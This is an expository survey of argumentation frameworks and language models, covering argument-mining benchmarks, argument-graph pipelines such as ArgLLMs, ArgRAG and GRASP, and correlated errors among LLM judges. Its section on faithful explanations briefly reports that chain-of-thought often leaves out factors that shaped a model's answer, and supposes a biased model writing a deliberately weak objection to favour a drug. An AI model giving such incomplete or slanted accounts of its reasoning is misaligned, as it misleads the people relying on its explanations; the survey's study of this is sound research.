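The chance of a correct verdict is often higher, because some errors make no difference. If a second laboratory had also found arsenic, *p* would stay rejected despite the false attack on *r*. Whether an error matters can also depend on the semantics. If we leave the waiter's attack on the ticket inspector's story out of the burglary graph, the suspect's denial is still accepted under preferred semantics, but it changes from undecided to accepted under grounded semantics. We also can't assume that errors are independent. Someone who thinks that distance discredits one laboratory will probably think the same of another.

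### The premise that nobody stated

Structured frameworks derive attacks, but this doesn't guarantee that the attacks are genuine. In ASPIC+, *f* cannot attack *r* by itself, since a laboratory's distance contradicts nothing in its report. The attack requires an added rule, such as "if a laboratory is two days away, its result is no evidence about the well". ASPIC+ then derives the attack even if the rule is a bad one.

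People now have to judge the rule instead of the attack arrow, which is still an improvement because they can see a bad rule and argue about it. *GroundWork* (2026), which describes an argument graph for people and language models to share, makes a similar point about support. An arrow records a relation but does not justify a claim, so each supported claim also needs grounds and a warrant, as in Toulmin's layout.

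People usually leave such rules unstated in ordinary arguments, and whether an objection is genuine can depend on them. If the laboratory had been counting bacteria, which multiply or die in the bottle, two days in the post would be a good reason to doubt the result. The same objection is then a genuine attack on the bacteria count but irrelevant to the original report, and the reader needs some knowledge of chemistry and biology to see this.

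Conversations leave out even more. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Reddit thread about the 2016 US presidential debates. One comment reads "he's killing it" and another reads "You are wrong". Readers need the rest of the thread to connect them.

### How well programs find attacks

*Argument mining* automatically extracts arguments, and the relations between them, from ordinary text. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, divide it into four steps: splitting the text into segments, classifying each segment (as a premise or a claim, for example), identifying which segments are related, and labelling each relation as support or attack.

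Published scores differ widely because they cover different steps. Two common measures are *precision*, the share of the reported links that are real, and *recall*, the share of the real links that the program reports. The *F1 score* combines them and is high only when both are high. These are some recent results for *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots:

| Task | Model | Result |
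|---|---|---|
| Say whether a text is for or against a given thesis | GPT-5.2 | 91.9% correct |
| The same, with "no argument" as a third option | GPT-5.2 | 78.0% correct |
| Say whether two given passages are related, and if so how | LLaMA-3-70B | F1 of 0.747 |
| Sixteen argument-mining tasks, averaged | GPT-4.1 | F1 of 0.597 |
| Find the arguments and all their links in a conversation | Qwen2.5-14B | Precision 0.44, recall 0.22 |

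The first two rows come from *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026). The 78.0 per cent is for a collection of about 25,000 sentences on topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. More than half the sentences contain no argument, so a program that always answered "no argument" would score 56 per cent. Earlier scores were about 58 per cent for BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, and 68.5 per cent for a combination of BERT and GPT-4. The newer models still have trouble with implicit criticism, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. Asking in four wordings and taking a vote typically added a few points.

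An attack graph must show which arguments attack which, as well as the side each argument is on. In the well example, *f* and *p* are both on the side of drinking the water, but the false attack comes from linking *f* to *r*. The third row covers judgments about such links in medical abstracts that somebody had already divided into passages. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) cites that work as the closest comparison for its own labelling of support, attack and neutral pairs.

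Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, collected 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets and ran 11 language models on them. Five of the 16 argument-mining tasks ask how two given passages are related. GPT-4.1 did best on mining when it saw four solved examples first, and telling it to reason step by step instead lowered its average score from 0.597 to 0.542. These averages are weak evidence of how well it identifies attacks, because they also cover tasks such as splitting a document at exactly the right places, one of which GPT-4.1 scored only 0.212 on.

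The task in the last row is the closest to building an attack graph of a real dispute. Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on the BBC programme *Question Time*, Reddit threads and a collaborative mystery game. On *Question Time*, fewer than half of the links that the best model reported were real, and it missed nearly four-fifths of the real ones. On the mystery game, its precision was 0.27 and its recall 0.08. The models mainly struggled to find which statements were linked. When they paired the right two, they almost always recognised support and usually recognised attack.

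The number of possible pairs helps to explain this. A debate with 39 arguments has 1,482 possible arrows, of which perhaps 40 are real. A program that wrongly reports an attack for 1 per cent of the others will add about 14 false attacks. A test cannot reveal this problem if it supplies the right pairs and the program only has to label each one as support or attack.

These models were small even for 2025, so larger ones should do better. *GRASP* (2026), for example, reports that language models' attack scores recover the links between points and counterpoints on a debate website substantially better than chance.

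A good score on one dataset may not carry over to another. Feger, Boland and Dietze, in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025), reviewed datasets from 2008 to 2024 and tested whether leading classifiers trained on some could handle others. They concluded that the classifiers had learned their datasets rather than argument in general. A classifier can do well within one dataset by picking up cues tied to its topics, which don't help elsewhere. Language models that work from instructions depend less on one training set, but the fall in scores from *Question Time* to the mystery game shows that they still have this problem.

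### Recovering a hidden debate graph

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could recover the structure of a whole debate and use it to judge the arguments. They used debates that people had already turned into graphs: 19 from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The DebatePedia graphs averaged 13 arguments, and the acts had 39, 33 and 11. None of the graphs had cycles.

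Sanayei and colleagues removed the arrows and gave the models only a numbered list of arguments, in the order people had made them. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) to rank the arguments from most to least acceptable. QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, produced the reference ranking from the full graph, with a base score of 0.5 for every argument. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

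They tried six kinds of prompt. In the step-by-step prompts, they told the models to write out the attacks and supports before ranking, which made it possible to score the recovered arrows too. An arrow counted as correct only if both ends and its type were right. The table gives averages over the four models for five of the six kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Ranking, DebatePedia | Ranking, *Twelve Angry Men* | Arrows (F1), DebatePedia | Arrows (F1), *Twelve Angry Men* |
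|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 | | |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | | |
| Step by step, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three examples | **0.46** | **0.35** | **0.71** | 0.56 |

Even the best prompt produced only moderate agreement with QuAD, and agreement was lower for the longer debates. The correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the act with 39, and 0.28 for the act with 33.

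The models also relied on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled them without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's correlation under the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models. Training in step-by-step reasoning did not obviously help. DeepSeek R1, which has this training, matched the strongest of the four on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, and it often failed to follow the required output format.

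A model can correlate poorly with QuAD without being wrong, however. When base scores are equal, QuAD gives a strength of 0.5 to every argument that nobody answered or supported, regardless of content. A model that marked down the remark about the laboratory's distance as irrelevant would therefore lose points. Sanayei and colleagues justify QuAD partly by the Belgrade experiments on human judgment, but those experiments did not test QuAD's scores.

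The arrow scores are therefore better evidence of whether models can identify attacks. They also suggest that it would be better for the model to list the arrows and for a short program to calculate the QuAD ranking from them. The program's calculation is exact, so any remaining errors come from the arrows.

Nobody appears to have published the same test with the models of 2026. The four models tested are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. On the test that allows "no argument" as an answer, GPT-5.2 scored almost ten points higher than GPT-4 with BERT, but on the plain for-or-against test it gained only 2.4 points. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) provides some more direct evidence, reporting that its multi-stage system adequately recovers the structure of textbook arguments,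 though these are much tidier than a jury's quarrel.

### Asking what the attack assumes

Walton's critical questions can test an attack on an argument as well as the argument itself. The village trusts the laboratory because it is in a position to know, so a genuine objection should show that the laboratory could not know about the arsenic, did not report it, or is unreliable. The laboratory's distance matters only if a delay can make the result unreliable. The questions turn a vague remark about distance into a specific claim that somebody can check.

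This works only if the checker can recognise which scheme an argument uses. In ArgBench, three of the larger open models scored at most about 0.33 when choosing among seven scheme labels. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) told a model to use Walton's schemes but did not give it a list of permitted names. For 27 of 385 arguments, the model gave a label that was not one of his schemes, such as "undercutter argument".

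A system can also put the burden of proof on the attacker, who has to state the premise behind the attack so that the other side can attack that premise. The villager who mentions the distance then has to claim that two days in the post make arsenic tests unreliable, and a chemist can deny this. The attack then fails, but the true statement about the distance is still accepted. The extended frameworks in which arguments attack attacks give the same result. But the chemist's reply is also an attack, and somebody could make another false attack against it. The procedure works best when both sides have the knowledge and the motive to find each other's mistakes.

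Bąba and Chudziak automated such challenges in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where language models defend rival labels for the same relation. The models debate only when the system is unsure of its first answer. They found that debate helped only below a certain level of confidence, and that debating confident labels added doubt without improving accuracy, which makes the method a poor safeguard against confident mistakes.

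### Exact checks, reviewers and people

Their later paper proposes starting with the reliable checks that take the least effort. A simple program looks for missing fields, broken links, cycles and quotations that do not appear in the source. An argumentation solver then evaluates the graph. Language models review only what these exact methods cannot decide, and people settle whatever is still in doubt.

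A language model should not do all the checking. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts, both as drawn and with 404 structural errors planted in them. Its instructions were based on those in *CAF-Gen* (2026), a system in which one model builds a graph and another criticises it. Gemini caught nearly all the errors, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6 per cent of the correct graphs its verdict changed between identical runs. It objected more often to graphs that contained exceptions, sometimes because it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. A simple program made none of these mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph.

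No structural check can detect the false attack on the laboratory's report, however, because the arrow is well formed. The solver's output might reveal it in a text by a single author. If the author argues that the water is unsafe and the solver rejects that claim, somebody has probably mislabelled a link. In a debate between two sides, a rejected claim is not evidence of a mislabelled link, because one side may really have lost.

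People can check each attack themselves. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes a tool that lets users add arguments to a graph built by a language model, so they can answer a bad objection. Checking every attack takes a lot of work, as the team that mapped *The Moral Maze* found. A program can reduce this work by deleting arrows one at a time and listing those whose removal changes the verdict. In the well example, the list contains only the false attack. If a second laboratory also reports arsenic, the list contains only that laboratory's attack on *p*. This method misses attacks that nobody recorded and errors that matter only in combination.

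Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In Pietroń and colleagues' test, annotators labelled 25,000 sentences as "for", "against" or "no argument", and their agreement was 0.723, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Giving attacks weights

A system can give a doubtful attack a low weight instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. If the false attack on the laboratory has a weight of 0.1, DF-QuAD gives *p* a strength of 0.26, close to the 0.25 it has without the attack.

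Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compared two ways of scoring arguments on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions. In the first, a language model gave each argument a single score for both its validity and its bearing on its target. In the second, the model scored these separately and used the second score as the weight of the arrow from the argument to its target. Separate scores raised accuracy from 76.72 to 78.41 per cent, or about 37 more correct answers.

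This gain is small and may not come from the weights themselves. Each argument in these graphs has only one target, so a single low score could also have removed the effect of a true but irrelevant remark. The model may have answered two narrow questions better than one broad one.

A weight can come from asking a model for a number, but Alfano and colleagues also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output, as a measure of its confidence. One sign of mislabelling is a speaker who appears to attack their own argument, which people seldom do. Such self-attacks made up 17.75 per cent of the attacks when the labels came from prompting alone, and 7.17 per cent with Alfano and colleagues' method.

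But a model that is sure that distance discredits a laboratory will give the false attack a high weight. Even low weights can fail if there are enough attacks. Suppose the laboratory's opponents make fifty irrelevant remarks, each with a base score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, they reduce the strength of the laboratory's report from 0.5 to 0.04, almost as if somebody had refuted it. Ignoring every attack below some minimum weight would prevent this, but somebody has to choose the minimum, and a genuine objection that the model underrated would be ignored too.

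## Language models that build an argument graph before answering

Argument mining extracts arguments from disputes that people have already had, but a language model can also write both sides of a dispute itself. A gradual semantics can then calculate an answer from those arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call such systems argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. They wanted to produce answers that people could trace back to reasons and dispute, without losing accuracy. They tested the systems on deciding whether statements such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" are true.

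### One claim, step by step

The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Write the arguments.** One prompt asks the model for a short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The model may reply that it has no convincing argument. In the deeper version, the same prompts then ask for a supporter and an attacker of each of these arguments, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
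2. **Score the arguments.** In a separate prompt, the model gives its confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument makes a compelling case for or against its target. This becomes the argument's base score.
3. **Score the claim.** The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.
4. **Calculate.** DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the answer is "true" if this is above 0.5.

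For the claim about Kepler, the open model Mixtral generated a supporting argument that his works were once controversial and scored it 0.85. It scored an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records 0.70. The balance is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, which raises a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.575. Freedman and colleagues report 0.75, which the formula gives if Mixtral's own confidence in the claim was about 0.7. Most of the final score would then have come from the model's initial confidence, although Mixtral had labelled the claim false when asked directly.

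Now suppose we add a second layer, with invented scores:

| Argument | Base score | Its attacker | Its supporter | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His works were controversial | 0.85 | A controversial book need not be banned (0.6) | Censors disliked astronomy at the time (0.5) | 0.765 |
| Precise records are lacking | 0.70 | Missing records don't show that there was no ban (0.8) | Other bans left clear records (0.4) | 0.42 |

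The claim's strength rises to 0.67 from a neutral start, and to 0.80 from a start of 0.7.

With only one layer and a neutral start, the formula gives the answer whose argument scored higher. Quadratic energy would give the same answer, and in Freedman and colleagues' tests, the two semantics had identical accuracy in this version for every model. If the claim starts at 0.7, the attacker has to outscore the supporter by about 0.29 to bring it down to 0.5.

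### How much the arguments add

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exams. The baselines were a direct question, a request for a confidence score, and *chain-of-thought* prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before answering. These are the averages over the seven models:

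| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| One layer of arguments, neutral start | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Two layers of arguments, neutral start | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| One layer, claim starts at the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Two layers, claim starts at the model's confidence | 73% | 65% | 58% |

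The second and sixth rows both use the model's confidence in the claim, so comparing them shows what the arguments contribute. Adding arguments changed the average by about one point, raising it on two datasets and lowering it on the third. Arguments without that confidence did four to six points worse than the confidence score alone. Chain of thought, which also generates extra text but has no formal step, had the highest average on all three datasets.

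The larger GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the medical claims. It was right on 85 per cent when asked directly, 83 per cent with one layer of arguments starting from its own confidence in the claim, and 74 per cent with one layer starting from a neutral value. In November 2026, Han and colleagues found that the neutral version was also less accurate than direct prompting on debates. Since accuracy doesn't improve, the case for ArgLLMs depends on the quality of their explanations.

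### Arguments from retrieved passages

Arguments that a model writes from memory repeat any errors in that memory. Many systems therefore search a collection of documents first and give the model the passages they find, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). But the passages may be irrelevant or contradict each other. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses the passages as the arguments.

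ArgRAG retrieves 5 or 10 passages, and a language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. ArgRAG drops the irrelevant passages, and the model marks which of the rest support or contradict each other. The claim and the remaining passages all start with a strength of 0.5. Passages that contradict each other form cycles, so ArgRAG computes the final strengths with Potyka's continuous version of the quadratic energy model. If no passage is relevant, the language model answers without retrieved passages.

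In Zhu and colleagues' example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. One passage says that caffeine speeds up reactions, another that coffee improves attention, and a third that caffeine doesn't improve reaction time. Counting only the arrows to the claim gives it a strength of 0.6. But the first two passages also support each other, and the first and third attack each other. With these links included, the strengths of the three passages settle at 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39, and that of the claim at 0.67.

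Zhu and colleagues tested this on PubHealth, a set of claims about public health, with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also used RAGuard, a set of claims by US presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit. The table shows accuracy with ten passages:

| Dataset and model | No passages | Ordinary RAG | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 72.2% | 85.5% |
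| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 | 76.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 77.1% | 71.3% | 81.3% |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5% | 71.6% | 80.4% |

Ordinary RAG did worse than answering without passages, so much of ArgRAG's advantage over it comes from avoiding that drop. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same passages also scored well below ArgRAG, so generating more text doesn't explain the gain.

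Part of the gain comes from what amounts to a vote among the passages. Zhu and colleagues also tried the system without arrows between passages, and it still beat the model working without passages. Since every passage starts at 0.5, this version accepts the claim if at least as many passages support it as contradict it. Adding the arrows improved accuracy further, especially on RAGuard, but made the results more sensitive to the wording of the prompts. The choice of semantics mattered little.

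ArgRAG's advantage disappeared in Han and colleagues' tests, which used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three other fact-checking datasets. One was CONFACT, which *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced to test how systems handle contradictory sources of varying credibility. ArgRAG scored 3 to 16 points lower than the same model reading the same passages, and lower than the model without passages. The two studies differ in models, datasets and passages, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But equal base scores are a poor fit for CONFACT, because they give a gossip site as much weight as a medical journal.

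In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) build general argument graphs in advance from documents such as clinical guidelines, rather than running retrieval afresh for every claim. Their system, ArgEval, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition that determines when it applies. For example, one objection to a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For a particular patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. They report that ArgEval performs competitively with a reasoning model while needing much less computation per case.

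### Leaving the last word to a model

ArgLLMs and ArgRAG let the formula decide. In other systems, the graph only advises a language model, which gives the final answer.

Han and colleagues describe ArgCheck (2026), which collects evidence, uses priorities between sources and passes the evidence accepted under grounded semantics to a model for the final judgment. They tested a similar method of their own, in which another model scores each passage's credibility. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. Attacks therefore only go from higher to lower credibility, so the graph has no cycles, and preferred or stable semantics would give the same result as grounded semantics.

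One question in CONFACT is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A news headline said it did, but the body of the same report and a correction in *Time* said vomiting had caused the tear. Given the passages, DeepSeek answered "yes". The body of the report had a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline had 0.40, so the body defeated the headline. Given the scores and a list of the accepted passages, DeepSeek correctly answered "no".

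On CONFACT with ten passages, Han and colleagues also measured what each piece of advice contributed:

| What the model received besides the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| The list of accepted passages | 76.7% |
| Credibility scores | 78.5% |
| Both | 80.3% |

The formal result helped only when the model was also given the scores behind it, and even then the gain was about two points. One reason is that the graph often accepted every passage and so added nothing. This happened for 73 per cent of the CONFACT questions, and for 82 and 94 per cent in the other two datasets, on which the method did slightly worse than ordinary RAG. Using the method only when the graph rejected at least one passage beat ordinary RAG on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. However, Han and colleagues adopted this rule after analysing results on the same datasets, so the gain may be smaller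 on new ones.

LLM-ASPIC+ (2025) is closer to structured argumentation. It extracts rules and preferences between them, computes a grounded extension, and uses that extension to guide the model that gives the final answer. ARGORA (2026) combines QBAFs from several model "experts" and can override their result to match a judge's. Both can correct for a bad graph, but the final answer may then not follow from the graph.

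### Turning confidence into base scores

In a pilot study with two models and two datasets, Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts that asked for a confidence score. Accuracy based on the claim's score alone ranged from 59.6 to 65.0 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt. That difference is larger than any gain from adding arguments in the main experiment.

Base scores from other sources have had mixed results. When Zhu and colleagues used search relevance scores as base scores, accuracy was lower than with a uniform base score of 0.5. A passage can closely match the words of a claim and still be unreliable. In Han and colleagues' test, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points when a model estimated ArgRAG's base scores, but it stayed below ordinary RAG in every setting.

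People often find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to score each one, and the same might be true of models. *ART* (2026) describes a system that has a language model compare the arguments under a claim in pairs and derives their strengths from the results. The model doesn't have to give a confidence score, but the strengths still depend on its judgment.

### Training through the formula

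Most of these systems use models that were not trained to score arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains the scoring on whether it leads to the right answer, so nobody has to label individual arguments with scores. This works because small changes in the base scores produce small, calculable changes in DF-QuAD's result. If a true claim ends at 0.4, the training procedure can work backwards through the formula and adjust the scores to bring the claim closer to 1.

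The claim always gets a starting score of 0.5, so that score can't settle the answer. A final strength of at least 2/3 means "true", at most 1/3 means "false", and anything between means "uncertain". Freedman and colleagues trained the scorer, and they used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. A program rewarded that model when its arguments put the claim in the right range.

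The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 1,000 training claims. One test set had 750 claims, split evenly between true, false and uncertain. The other had 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, with each class given equal weight in the score. Guessing would score about 33 per cent on either set.

| Method | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
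| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Graph, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Graph, scores from a prompt | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained argument writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Graph, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Graph, both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

The trained scorer beat the prompted scores by 9 points on the mixed claims and 5 on AVeriTeC. Both versions used the same arguments, so the gain came from the scores. The trained scorer was about 2 points ahead of the best direct answers on one dataset and 2.5 behind on the other. This is a better result than in the earlier ArgLLM tests, but it doesn't show that argument graphs are more accurate than direct training.

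The gain also depended on the training data. This scorer was trained on arguments written by GPT-5. When trained by the same method on Qwen's own arguments, it reached only 58.8 per cent on the mixed claims.

The DF-QuAD formula limits these systems when there are many arguments. If every score is 0.5 and each side has at least two arguments, the claim's score stays between 1/3 and 2/3, so the answer is always "uncertain". Even three supporters at 0.9 against three attackers at 0.6 give the claim only 0.53, because DF-QuAD treats each side as nearly conclusive and the two almost cancel out.

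### Are the graphs faithful explanations?

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning is often unfaithful. Dejl and colleagues cite work showing that models leave out factors that affected their answers. An ArgLLM computes its answer directly from the arguments and scores in its graph, using a formula that anybody can check. Freedman and colleagues call this "procedural faithfulness", which accurately describes what the formula guarantees.

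The guarantee doesn't cover how the model produced the arguments and scores. In the more accurate version of the original ArgLLM, the largest influence is often the model's confidence in the claim. For Kepler, the graph would show a starting score of about 0.7 with no reason for it. Starting from 0.5 removes this unexplained number, but accuracy falls by several points. This suggests that the model's confidence reflects information about the claim that its arguments and their scores don't capture.

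A model may also judge a claim before writing arguments about it. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several models, includes a prompt that tells Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether the claim is likely to be true, then write mostly agreeing arguments if so and mostly disagreeing ones if not. Even if the later calculation is exact, the balance of arguments partly reflects the model's earlier verdict.

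Training can also make the scores less informative. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and Freedman and colleagues checked whether the scorers ranked them in the same order. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.88 for prompted scores but 0.71 for the trained scorer from the table. Adding a training objective that rewarded correct ranking raised the trained scorer's correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the mixed claims from 67.7 to 58.4 per cent. The scorer receives the claim as well as the argument, so it may have learned to base its scores partly on the claim. A score of 0.9 therefore may not mean that the argument is good.

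Suppose a model's training has biased it in favour of a particular drug. When it assesses the claim that the drug is safe, it might write a weak objection and score it 0.2, although a serious study had found liver damage. Every step of the calculation would be correct, but the graph would show neither the bias nor the study. A doctor who knows the study could see the weak objection in the graph and add the study's finding.

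Arguments from outside documents are easier to check than arguments from a model's memory. With ArgRAG, a reader can open each passage labeled as contradicting the claim and see whether it does. But the reader can't tell whether the model wrongly discarded a passage as irrelevant unless the system also lists the passages it removed.

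## Using an argument graph to judge a debate

ArgLLMs and ArgRAG check single claims. In a debate, the two sides have already made their arguments, and the task is to decide which ones stand or who won. The usual automated approach gives a language model the whole transcript and asks for a verdict. With an argument graph, the model instead makes many small judgments about which argument attacks which, and a formula computes the verdict from them. The hope is that models answer small questions more consistently than large ones, and that people who doubt a verdict can look up the judgments behind it.

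### GRASP's formula

*GRASP*, by Diganta Misra and colleagues, describes a method of this kind for ranking the arguments in a debate. A language model reads every ordered pair of arguments and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first undermines the second. A debate with 20 arguments needs 380 ratings, and one with 40 needs 1,560. These ratings become the weights of the attacks in this formula:

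strength of *a* = (1 + β × defence of *a*) / (1 + α × attack on *a*)

The attack on *a* is the sum of its attackers' strengths, each multiplied by the weight of its attack. The defence of *a* comes from the arguments that attack those attackers. Each defender contributes its strength multiplied by the weights of the two attacks on the path from it to *a*. The numbers α and β set how much attack and defence count. Every strength starts at 1, and the program recomputes them all until they settle. With α = 1 and β = 0, the result is a weighted h-categoriser.

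Misra and colleagues' worked example has the same structure as the wet-streets example, with one argument added. C (the neighbour meant a different street) attacks B (the city cleaned the streets), which attacks A (it rained), both with weight 1. The new argument D, perhaps that the neighbour pointed vaguely at this street, attacks C with weight 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, D keeps a strength of 1 and C falls to 1/1.3 = 0.77. B's strength is (1 + 0.5 × 0.3)/(1 + 0.77) = 0.65, and A's is (1 + 0.5 × 0.77)/(1 + 0.65) = 0.84.

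The formula counts C's help to A twice, because C weakens A's attacker, B, and also adds to A's defence directly. Without D, and with β = 0.6 as in the main tests, C has a strength of 1, B 0.5 and A 1.6/1.5 = 1.07. A therefore ranks above C, although A is attacked and C is not. This breaks one of Misra and colleagues' conditions, that unattacked arguments should not rank below attacked ones.

### Six judges, 50 motions

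The test used 50 motions, such as a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Five language models wrote 40 separate arguments on each motion, and each model also debated itself, producing another 250 debates of 20 arguments each. Six other models then judged the arguments by ranking them directly and by rating attacks for GRASP.

Misra and colleagues used *Kendall's tau* to measure how much the judges agreed with one another. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

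| Method | Separate arguments | Self-debates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Direct ranking, with GRASP's criterion explained | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A tau of 0.62 means two judges order about 81 per cent of the pairs the same way, compared with about 67 per cent for direct ranking. In a debate about police searches, one argument was that warrants put the decision under independent oversight. Ranking directly, five models placed it 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th out of 20. With GRASP, five of the six models placed it first and the other placed it second.

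Much of this improvement probably comes from adding up many ratings. GRASP ranked arguments almost in reverse order of the total attack they received, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.96. Each total combines 19 or 39 ratings, so random variation in single ratings tends to cancel out. The defence term mattered more on small artificial graphs, where GRASP broke 0.3 per cent of the conditions that a good ranking should meet, compared with 7 per cent for a version without defence.

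Adding up the ratings is useful only if they reflect real attacks. Misra and colleagues tested whether they do on 12 pages from the debate website iDebate, where editors had paired 152 points with direct counterpoints. The models gave the paired counterpoints an average attack weight of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for all the other possible attacks on the same points. The paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker for 23 per cent of the points and among the top five for 67 per cent.

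So the ratings are informative, but they also include many weak attacks. With about 25 arguments on a page and these averages, the editors' counterpoint supplies only about 8 per cent of the total attack on its point. Some of the remaining attack must be genuine, since arguments on opposite sides often conflict, but the total depends heavily on how readily a model rates arguments as conflicting.

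### Agreement is not accuracy

GRASP measures what Misra and colleagues call *structural sufficiency*, which is how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph. They don't claim that it finds the truth. They tested whether GRASP predicts which side people find more convincing, using 5,717 online debates with human votes. It picked the winner 49 per cent of the time, and its scores had almost no correlation (−0.009) with the margin of victory.

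They conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness are different things. That may well be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. The attack weights came from an older, smaller model, not from the six judges, so poor weights could also explain the result. Always guessing that the side against the motion won would have been right in 59 per cent of the full set of 6,967 debates.

No test has shown whether GRASP's rankings are correct. Agreement between judges cannot show this, because judges can share the same mistakes. In the village well example, if all six models treated a laboratory's distance as a reason to reject its arsenic test, they would agree perfectly that the water is safe.

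Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, the correlation ρ between errors was 0.21, so their votes counted as about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their votes counted as only 1.4. Using models from different companies did not help. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still right slightly more often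 than a majority vote of the mixed group.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a task closer to GRASP's. Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. On 51 items every model was wrong, and in about half of these errors the model answered "contradiction" when most people did not. Contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5 per cent of items. If GRASP's judges share this tendency, they will report the same false attacks, and the formula will turn these into very similar rankings.

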